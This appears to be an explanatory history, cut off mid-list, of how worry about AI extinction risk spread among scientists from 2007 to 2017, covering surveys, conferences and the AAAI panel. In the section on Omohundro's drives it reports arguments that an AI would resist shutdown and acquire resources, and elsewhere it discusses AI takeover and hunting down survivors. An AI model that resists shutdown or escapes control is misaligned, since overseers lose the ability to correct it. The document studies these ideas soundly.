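# How concern about extinction risk from AI spread among scientists, 2007–2017

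## What was meant by extinction risk from technology, and who worried about it in 2007?

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that machines more capable than people could end the human species. Nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and self-copying microscopic robots had raised similar fears well before AI attracted much notice. In 2007 a small circle of philosophers, futurists and computer scientists took the risk from AI seriously, but few AI researchers did. By 2017 thousands of people had signed an open letter on making AI safe, and the median respondent to a large survey of machine learning researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5%.

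### The terms

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) classified risks by how many people they affect and how severely. He counted the theft of a car as personal and endurable, and a genocide as local and terminal. An *existential risk* is global and terminal, meaning that the outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A disaster can meet this definition without killing everyone, for instance if civilisation collapsed and the survivors never rebuilt it. Bostrom included all-out nuclear war, partly because nobody can be sure that humanity would recover from it. He excluded a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan because humanity as a whole could recover.

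*Global catastrophic risk* is a wider class that also includes disasters that kill millions or billions of people without ending humanity, such as a pandemic that kills one person in ten. The difference matters when someone asks for probabilities, because a person could expect such a pandemic this century and still think extinction almost impossible.

Bostrom also treated risk as subjective, meaning that it depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was impossible, but Bostrom still counted the test as an existential risk because the knowledge of the time left some doubt. By that standard, ignorance alone can be enough to make something an existential risk, so it is easy to include AI but hard to say how it ranks among the others.

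*Machine learning* means building programs that improve from data instead of following hand-written rules. An early example is Arthur Samuel's checkers program. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, the AI researcher Donald Michie (1973) recounts that it learned to play like a good county player, far above Samuel's own level. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) is the usual survey term for human-level AI, but its definition differs from one survey to another. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) used it for a machine able to do most human jobs no worse than an ordinary person does.

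*Superintelligence* means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. A machine that outdid the best physicists, generals and negotiators at their own work would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it can do nothing else. An *intelligence explosion* is the hypothesis that AI able to improve AI would rapidly pass far beyond human ability. For example, a program might take a year to design its successor, which would take a month to design the next one, and so on. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they have built, for example because a trading program has copied itself onto computers its owners cannot find.

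### The argument about machines

The core argument starts with the statistician I. J. Good (1965), who imagined in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, leaving human intelligence far behind. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a capable system with almost any goal will tend to gather resources and protect itself, because it can achieve more with more resources and nothing once it is switched off. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a self-taught AI theorist, added that such a system could harm people without hating them, because their bodies are made of atoms it could use for something else. If the machine outmatches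 everyone who might stop it, people lose control, and their survival depends on whether the builders gave it goals that leave room for human life.

Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he did not mean it as a warning. He added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", but did not dwell on it. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, quoted the passage in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, but no one had done so by 2007.

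Omohundro gave the most explicit account of why a machine with a harmless goal might still cause harm. He presented the argument in a ten-minute talk in Memphis in March 2008 and posted a transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He starts from any system that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whether it runs on neural networks, logical rules or something else. A powerful system could change its own code. A better algorithm would help it for the rest of its existence, so it would benefit greatly from improving itself. A mistake that altered its goal would do damage for just as long, so it would also benefit from making its goal explicit and protecting it.

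At this point the talk turns to a theorem from economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy without ever improving its position, and anyone who spots the pattern can exploit it. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent avoids this sort of exploitation only if it behaves as though it gave every outcome *o* a number *u(o)* and chose the action *a* with the largest value of

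Σ p(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*),

where p(*o* | *a*) is the probability that the agent attaches to the outcome if it takes that action. Now let *u* count games of chess won. Suppose that a chess robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on and none if someone turns it off. A step that cuts the chance of a shutdown by one percentage point is then worth ten games, and no term in the sum rewards the robot for letting an engineer reach the plug. The same calculation favours getting hold of more energy, matter and computing hardware, whoever happens to own them. Omohundro compared the result to a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

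Omohundro called these tendencies drives because they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them, so he was warning against careless design rather than predicting certain disaster. His argument also depended on the assumption that advanced systems will come close to the rational agent of economic theory, because a machine able to inspect itself would remove its own irrationalities before any rival could exploit them. This was plausible in theory, but nobody in 2007 had a machine on which to test it. Mark Waser, another participant in these early debates, also had no experimental evidence when he argued in 2008 that ethics is an attractor in the space of intelligent behaviour, which would make highly capable machines less of a threat than Omohundro supposed.

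Yudkowsky was warier of general claims about what machines will do. In the draft of his chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) urged readers not to ask what "AIs" will want, because possible minds vary far more widely than human ones. That advice is in some tension with Omohundro's claim about systems "of any design". Yudkowsky also described the "fallacy of the giant cheesecake", the argument that because a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes. This ignores whether the superintelligence would have a motive to bake them, and the same reasoning fails equally for confident predictions of doom and of miracle cures. Yudkowsky feared that builders might assemble working algorithms without understanding the whole and wrongly assume that the result would be friendly. He used the term "Friendly AI" for the knowledge needed to prevent this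 mistake. It is a forerunner of what people now call AI safety research, meaning work to make AI systems do what people intend and to reduce the risk of serious harm.

### Takeover as a question for specialists in 1972

Computer scientists had discussed this risk for decades. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) gives a timeline of early ideas that goes back to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Michie, of the University of Edinburgh, reported in *Nature* on a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. One question concerned the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who replied called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

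The poll is weak evidence. Michie does not say how many people answered the takeover question, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a page by a research group that collects such polls, notes that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. A takeover need not mean extinction either, and most respondents expected machine intelligence to enhance human culture. Almost all of them thought that computers at adult human level were at least twenty years off. Müller and Bostrom reprint those answers as percentages (1% for ten years, 17% for twenty, 19% for fifty, 25% for more than fifty), but the figures add up to 62, so they look more like numbers of respondents.

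The 1972 poll does show that specialists could disagree about machine takeover even when machines could do very little. The achievements in the same article include a Stanford robot that could assemble a car's water pump from two pieces, a gasket and six screws. Any explanation that ties the worry closely to technical progress has to account for that disagreement.

In June 1972, ten men from machine intelligence research and connected industries met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss threats to humanity from intelligent machines. According to Michie's fairly sober summary, the group foresaw computer networks running a city's telephones, traffic, police and banking, and a population dependent on systems that nobody could fully understand or control. The group proposed auditing procedures for programs and research on programs that could understand other programs. The historical study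 *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* finds that the participants put off action because, they said, 1972 was "too early". It argues that this reason was disingenuous, and that they feared for their funding and had political views of their own about the future. The postponement is on record, but motives are hard to prove fifty years later.

### The few who wrote about extinction before 2007

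When the subject came back, AI was one concern among several. The bibliography of the encyclopedia entry *Extinction, Human* lists Eric Drexler's 1985 book on nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules) and John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996). *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in *Wired* magazine, brought the theme to a much larger public. In it, Bill Joy, chief scientist at the large computer maker Sun Microsystems, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, called the article controversial and described it as a challenge to technologists to face the moral side of their work. Joy said his unease began with a chance meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998.

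Bostrom's 2002 paper was the first of these works to set AI in a ranked list. He ordered the ways in which intelligent life might end suddenly, roughly by how probable he thought them:

1. deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. nuclear holocaust
3. the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we unknowingly live
4. badly programmed superintelligence
5. a genetically engineered biological agent

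Bostrom ranked nanotechnology accidents, natural disease and asteroids lower. His example for the fourth item was a machine that, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. He offered the ranking, which put the simulation hypothesis third, as a basis for discussion. He was surprised by how little systematic work existed, and attributed this to the novelty of the technologies, the speculative and interdisciplinary subject, and a dislike of depressing topics.

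In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees, a very senior scientist, published a book on threats to humanity's survival. In 2007 Jason Matheny published a review in the journal *Risk Analysis* on reducing the risk of human extinction. Almost nothing had yet been written about the risk from AI in particular. Yudkowsky reported that as of January 2006 he could find no major works to cite on AI's global catastrophic risks, and he described the researchers and donors working on any existential risk as a "presently tiny" group. He had an interest in saying so because he worked in that group, but Bostrom had noted the same gap four years earlier.

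Two small institutes gave these people somewhere to work. The Singularity Institute in California, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, employed Yudkowsky. Its *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) was a near-book-length treatment of how to build a machine with benevolent goals. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's purpose as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, under Bostrom, had a broader remit. Its web page *Global Catastrophic Risks* lists such risks as one of four research programmes and records a July 2008 conference where the institute informally surveyed participants on how they rated the various dangers. Rees wrote the foreword to the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which included Yudkowsky's chapter.

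### The mood of AI research

Most AI researchers had other concerns. Müller and Bostrom write that human-level AI had become "merely a long-term guiding idea" for a field working on specific scientific and engineering problems, and that only a small minority pursued general AI directly. Yudkowsky conceded that AI had a reputation for making huge promises and failing to deliver. Deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, did not dominate the field until about 2012.

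A 2006 poll gives some idea of expectations. Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50 for the 50th anniversary of the meeting there that AI researchers count as the start of their field. The audience included many prominent researchers, all the living participants of the original meeting, some graduate students with military research funding and a few theoreticians. In one question, they voted on the earliest date at which machines would "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence".

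| Answer | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 | 5% |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 | 2% |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 | 11% |
| More than 50 years | 50 | 41% |
| Never | 50 | 41% |

The wording echoes the proposal for the 1956 meeting, which conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. Fifty of the 123 people who voted at the anniversary thus rejected their field's founding conjecture. Anyone who held that view would have thought an intelligence explosion impossible.

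But the strict wording of the question probably inflated the number of "never" votes. "Every other aspect" can include humour, grief and perhaps consciousness, and a machine could be dangerous without any of them. Other answers from the same day support this reading. One question asked when people would understand the basic operations of the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Of 89 voters, 44 chose a date within fifty years or thought that we already understood enough, and only 19 chose "never". A similar question about the architecture of the brain drew 15 "never" votes out of 110. So the voters were more divided over what machines might eventually do than the famous double 41% suggests. The poll had no way to influence anyone outside the room, because the organisers did not publish the results, which reached print only after Müller and Bostrom asked for them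 years later.

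## How did AI rank among feared technologies in 2008, and how does it rank now?

The Dartmouth voters considered only AI. In 2008, participants at a conference in Oxford estimated the dangers of AI, nuclear war, pandemics and nanotechnology, and ranked AI joint first as a cause of human extinction. AI ranked first again in a larger exercise in 2022, but participants' estimates of how likely it was to cause extinction differed by a factor of about eight.

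### The Oxford conference

The Future of Humanity Institute hosted the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. On the first evening it launched *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an essay collection edited by Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic. The conference programme (Future of Humanity Institute, 2008) lists 21 lectures. Four dealt with asteroids, comets, exploding stars or the far future of the universe, two with nuclear weapons, and two with disease and biotechnology. Others covered climate change, social collapse, insurance, the diversity of rainforests and the psychology of doomsday beliefs.

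Only one lecture, given by Yudkowsky on the last day, was about AI. In his summary in the institute's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008), he argued that people may overlook intelligence as a force for good or harm because it is so hard to analyse. Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix followed with a talk on molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building products atom by atom. They thought it could set off an arms race and a global war.

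Bostrom told the opening session that all the biggest existential risks come from human activity. Ronald Bailey, a journalist whose travel the institute paid for, listed the main ones in Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?* as nuclear war, biotech plagues and nanotechnology arms races, but did not include AI. Bostrom may have mentioned AI and Bailey left it out, since Bostrom had ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth in 2002, but the omission is consistent with a programme in which one lecture out of 21 was about AI.

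### What the participants thought

In the institute's informal survey, participants gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) published the medians in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*.

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
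| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

AI's rank depended on the size of the disaster. For a million deaths, only a nanotech accident had a lower estimate than AI, but for extinction, AI tied with nanotech weapons for the highest. Only AI had the same median estimate for a billion deaths as for extinction, so participants seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. The extinction estimate was a tenth of the billion-death estimate for nuclear war, and a hundredth for a natural pandemic. This is roughly what one would expect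 from people who accepted Omohundro's argument, because a machine that acts to avoid being switched off has a reason to pursue survivors, unlike a virus.

The survey has serious limits. Sandberg and Bostrom do not say how many people answered. They excluded blank answers but note that some may have meant zero, which would make the medians too high. The respondents were attending a four-day conference on global catastrophe, so they probably worried about it more than most people, and judging by the programme, few of them worked on AI. The 5% is best read as the guess of interested outsiders, and surveys of AI researchers came later.

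It is possible to check whether the answers fit together. Suppose that the risks are independent, and leave out nuclear war because "all wars" already includes it. Humanity survives the century only if it survives each of the other seven causes, so the chance of extinction is

1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997) ≈ 0.156,

or about 16%, against the 19% that participants gave for extinction from any cause.

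The medians for individual causes need not combine to give the median for the total, so the gap does not show that anyone reasoned badly. If one participant gives AI a 10% chance of ending humanity, a second gives an engineered virus 10%, a third gives nanotechnology 10%, and each puts the other two causes at zero, the median for every cause is zero. Yet all three put the total at 10%. Participants also had unlisted dangers in mind, such as totalitarian world government, climate disasters, asteroid impacts and physics experiments. If these added up to about 4%, they would explain the whole gap.

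Oddly, the median for nanotech weapons is higher than the median for all wars together, although most uses of such weapons would presumably be acts of war. Perhaps participants had terrorists in mind, or pictured only familiar kinds of war when they answered the question about wars.

Another lecture bears on the smallest numbers in the table. Rafaela Hillerbrand, Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg pointed out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If *A* stands for "the argument is sound", the true chance of a disaster *X* is

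P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a calculation puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million. If one such calculation in a thousand contains a mistake that invalidates it, and the risk in that case is one in a hundred, the total risk is about eleven in a million. Almost all of that comes from the chance of a mistake. "Probing the Improbable" used the risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as its test case. The same problem affects any very low estimate of the risk from AI, for which there is even less established theory to rely on.

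### Nanotechnology, influenza and the Doomsday Clock

Nanotechnology later dropped out of these comparisons. Treder and Phoenix had called molecular manufacturing a near-future development, while admitting that nobody knew how long it would take. No one has yet built the machines they described. The 2022 tournament discussed below had no separate extinction question on nanotechnology, and tiny robots came up only as one of the weapons an AI might use.

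Fears about biology had a concrete basis that fears about superintelligence lacked, because scientists had made dangerous viruses in the lab. Ali Nouri told the Oxford audience that scientists had rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus, which killed 50 million people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. Scientists argued over whether the teams should publish their methods, and flu researchers suspended such work for a time. The dispute resumed in 2014, when the US government paused new funding for such experiments.

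The Doomsday Clock shows how another group of scientists saw these technologies. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, founded in 1945 by veterans of the atomic bomb project, sets the clock each year, with midnight representing catastrophe. The setting reflects a board's judgement and doesn't correspond to a fixed probability. It also covers disasters far short of extinction.

In January 2007 the Bulletin moved the Doomsday Clock from seven minutes to midnight to five. Its press release, *Doomsday clock moves forward 2 minutes* (2007), attributed the move to the failure to deal with nuclear weapons and climate change, and did not list AI as a reason. The board also considered nanotechnology and bioterrorism, according to BioEd Online's *Doomsday draws two minutes closer*. A news report reposted by Açık Radyo as *Climate resets 'Doomsday Clock'* adds that the assessment treated synthetic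 biology and genetic modification as a less immediate threat.

The Doomsday Clock stood at three minutes to midnight in 2015 and two and a half in 2017. In *A new abnormal* (2019), the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described the clock as a measure of vulnerability to nuclear weapons, climate change and "new technologies emerging in other domains".

AI now has its own place on the list. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been, and named AI alongside nuclear war, climate change and the misuse of biotechnology. But the board worried specifically about AI's military use, its power to spread disinformation and the possibility that it could help people design pathogens. The statement does not discuss machines that escape human control. It applies the phrase "a potentially existential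 threat to all life on Earth" only to mirror life, laboratory-made cells built from mirror images of natural molecules. These cells might spread through every ecosystem because normal controls on growth would not work on them.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) allows a closer comparison with 2008. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters had a strong record on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers paid for both accuracy and persuasive arguments. "Extinction" included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000, and "catastrophe" meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

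The table compares the tournament's median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 with those from Oxford. The figures for AI come from Rose Hadshar, those for nuclear weapons from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and those for pathogens from Bridget Williams. The totals come from the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

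| Cause of extinction | Oxford participants, 2008 | Experts in the field concerned, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Pathogens, natural and engineered | 2.05% | 1.01% | 0.012% |
| Nuclear weapons | 1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Any cause | 19% | 6% | 1% |

AI comes first in every column, at about five times the figure for nuclear weapons. The groups agree on that ratio even though the Oxford figure for AI is thirteen times the superforecasters'. They do not agree on disease, which the superforecasters thought far less likely than nuclear weapons to end humanity. Williams writes that every group in the tournament considered biological risk the least likely to cause extinction, but the specialists' medians do not support this. The seven biorisk experts gave pathogens a median of 1.01%, while the thirteen nuclear experts gave nuclear weapons a median of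 0.55%.

For catastrophe the order changes, with superforecasters giving nuclear weapons 4% and AI 2.13%. The Oxford participants had similarly thought nuclear war twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people. The AI experts gave AI 12%, and the nuclear experts gave nuclear weapons 8%. By most of these estimates, AI is less likely than nuclear war to cause a very large disaster but more likely to cause human extinction. *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary by Astral Codex Ten, suggests that this may be because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

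The teams' written arguments also considered whether anyone would survive. A nuclear war would probably hit the Northern Hemisphere harder, leaving people alive on remote Pacific islands, and forecasters disagreed about whether smoke from burning cities would cause a winter long and severe enough to starve them. Those who doubted the risk from AI similarly argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Others replied that an AI might keep improving itself until it had the means, and that it would need to succeed only once. The means they mentioned included engineered viruses and nuclear weapons, so the rows of the table overlap.

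Different expectations about the pace of AI explain only part of the gap between experts and superforecasters. After the tournament, the organisers asked some participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times as high, so the two groups also disagreed about what such AI would do.

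*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely moved either side, despite payments for persuasion. The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

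Both groups' estimates are open to doubt. The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. The organisers recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The organisers also could not reward accuracy on forecasts for 2100, which nobody can check yet, so they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk, but Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters' answers, and they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

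The wording of a question may matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, respondents who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. This is a *framing effect*, a change in answers caused by wording alone. The institute had not run the same test on experts or superforecasters, who may be less affected by wording.

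### Who was more accurate?

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Forecasters' short-range accuracy had no clear link with their views on extinction. The scores therefore give no reason to prefer the 3% estimate to the 0.38% estimate.

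Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school pupils. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across that result and three other tests of AI, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and experts 24.6%. If faster progress makes general AI by 2070 more likely than the superforecasters assumed, their own answers imply a higher risk of extinction. However, their median estimate of that risk was only 1% even when they assumed general AI would arrive by then.

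## What did AI researchers say when they were first asked, from 2008 to 2013?

The Oxford estimates of 2008 probably came mostly from people who did not work on AI. That year, a scientific society for AI researchers set up a panel of leading members to consider, among other things, whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. The panel thought this unlikely and recommended telling the public so. Respondents to polls over the next few years were gloomier, but most of them had attended conferences about human-level AI or the philosophy of AI.

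### The AAAI panel

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, convened the panel as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its 25 members included Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz and Margaret Boden. None of them worked for the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute.

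AAAI's terms of reference for its panel cite Good on the intelligence explosion, Vinge on the "singularity", films about machines that escape control, and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. AAAI asked the panel to review the concern about loss of control, consider when AI might reach human level, and say whether researchers needed guidelines. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) add that some members thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts. Their examples were Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film with the same title.

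The members divided into three groups. David McAllester led the group on the pace of progress, public concerns and control, Milind Tambe the one on disruptive advances and their timing, and David Waltz the one on ethics and law. After several months of emails and phone calls, 19 of the 25 members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Horvitz, Selman and six other members presented the study that July in a one-hour session at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), according to the conference's programme entry, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009).

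### What the panel concluded

McAllester's group reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. The group advised researchers to tell people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely, to explain why scientists felt comfortable, and to draw attention back to problems they could act on sooner.

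The interim report does not include those reasons. It gives no probabilities, so a reader cannot tell whether "low likelihood" meant one in ten or one in a million. It also contains no argument against Good or Omohundro, no count of how many members agreed, and no dates for human-level AI, although AAAI had asked about timing.

At least one member, McAllester, who led the group on control, held a different view. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Singularity* (2009) that McAllester had told him computers could out-think humans within the next couple of decades, and definitely would eventually. Fortnow was responding to a front-page New York Times article, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), which he thought read a bit like bad science fiction. The article opened with a robot that could find an electrical outlet and recharge itself, and the robot's picture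 was captioned "Servant now, master later?" The headline alone would have given readers nearly the opposite of the panel's overall view.

Despite its scepticism, the panel wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Verifying a program means showing that it behaves properly in every situation it can reach. An engineer might test the software for a railway crossing ten thousand times without seeing the barrier rise in front of a train, but only a proof can rule out that failure. Proofs are harder to find for programs that learn, because their behaviour depends on the data they learn from. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and separate analysis of its different forms, to work out how likely each was. Much of this would now count as AI safety research. The panel recommended it to avoid unexpected outcomes in general,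 and did not accept that machines were likely to take over.

The group on disruptive advances had apparently become a group on "shorter-term challenges" by the time of the interim report. It discussed using AI to protect privacy, handing control smoothly from a program to a person, and building machines that can explain their reasoning and their uncertainty. It worried that criminals or hostile governments might use AI in malware that studies a person for a long time before doing something harmful. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attack in 2009. The group on ethics and law asked who should be liable when an autonomous system causes unforeseen harm, and how people would respond to machines that appear to care about them.

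### Why the panel saw no emergency

The chairs chose Asilomar partly for its history. In 1975, molecular biologists met there to discuss recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different sources. Horvitz and Selman admired the report of that meeting and hoped to produce something similar. It was short and clear enough for both scientists and the public. But they thought the two situations were very different. The biologists had only recently gained the ability to modify genetic material, their field was moving fast, and they met during a moratorium on the research. AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its researchers called the pace somewhat disappointing.

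This was a reasonable argument against urgency in 2009, but it had little bearing on whether a machine more capable than people would be safe once built. It also depended on progress staying slow. In his slides for a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman wrote that many AI researchers had changed their minds within about five years as progress seemed to accelerate, although other panel members, such as Ng and Oren Etzioni, stayed sceptical.

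The final report had still not appeared when Horvitz and Selman (2012) reprinted the interim one in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays, with two replies. Itamar Arel, an AI researcher, thought the panel's conclusions reflected the frustration of researchers still waiting for a breakthrough. He expected that breakthrough to draw on brain science, as he said deep learning did, and thought it might come in the near future. He argued that researchers should start asking how long people would have before they could no longer control such machines. He wrote that dismissing these scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

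Vinge had compared humanity's future position to that of rabbits, but his reply was mild. He agreed with the panel that better tools for collaboration were important, and thought that talk about the singularity was only partly about avoiding disaster. He wrote that more and more people would join the effort over time, "mostly for happy reasons".

Grosz's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* traces the long-running Stanford project of that name back to the panel's Asilomar study.

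### Two small polls

In March 2009, a few weeks after the Asilomar meeting, Ben Goertzel, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Seventeen of the 21 were doing AI research. As Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, explain, they asked when AI would reach four milestones:

- passing the Turing test, by conversing well enough to be mistaken for a person
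- solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil
- doing scientific work of Nobel Prize quality
- going beyond human level

AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives median dates for AI passing the Turing test of 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. The median 50% dates for the third-grade and Nobel milestones were 2030 and 2045. Respondents changed their dates by only a few years when asked to assume an extra $100 billion a year for AGI research (a typing error made this $1 billion for some of them). Several thought that so much money would slow the field down, because researchers would spend their time on administration and chasing grants.

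Respondents also estimated the probability of a strongly negative outcome for humanity if the first AGI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Four put it above 60% in all three cases, but there was no consensus. Most gave different figures for different developers, and some worried more about people misusing AGI than about AGI itself. A strongly negative outcome could fall far short of extinction, so these answers are not estimates of existential risk.

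In the 2006 Dartmouth poll, 82% of voters chose "more than 50 years" or "never", while the typical AGI-09 respondent expected Nobel-quality science from machines by 2045. Goertzel and colleagues wrote that their results broadly agreed with the Dartmouth poll, which is hard to accept given this gap. The most likely explanation for the gap is that people who think human-level AI is impossible rarely attend conferences about building it. In the journal version, *How long until human-level AI?* (2011), Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel concluded more modestly that human-level AI in the near term deserved serious consideration.

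The Future of Humanity Institute polled the participants of its Winter Intelligence conference on 16 January 2011. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 completed forms, a response rate of about 41%. The survey defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can replace people in "virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median respondent gave such a machine a 10% chance of being developed by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150. Two respondents thought it would never be developed.

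When asked about harm, the participants divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad/existential catastrophe". Sandberg and Bostrom published only a chart of the answers, without averages. The two extremes received the most probability. Many individual participants gave high probabilities to both, so the result did not simply reflect a mix of optimists and pessimists at the conference. They seem to have thought that such a machine would change the world enormously, but to have been unsure whether the change would be good or bad.

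Philosophers, AI researchers and other academics did not differ significantly in their answers about the outcome. But the poll included only six philosophers and eight people from AI and robotics, so it could have detected only very large differences.

The participants also had to predict the result of a match a month away between IBM's computer Watson and human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Their median estimate of Watson's chances was 64.5%, and one person believed that it had already won. Watson won, but one quiz match is almost no evidence of how well anyone can predict the next century. Sandberg wrote in a blog post, *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011), that a small study of a self-selected group "doesn't prove anything in particular". He also noticed that the people who answer such surveys seem to think about the subject in similar ways, so agreement between polls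 may show only that the polls reached the same sort of people.

### The Müller–Bostrom survey

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom tried to reach a wider range of experts in 2012 and 2013. They invited about 550 people from four groups:

- participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised
- participants in two conferences on AGI and its risks, held together in Oxford in December 2012, which Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted
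- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers
- the 100 most cited living authors in AI, according to a Microsoft database

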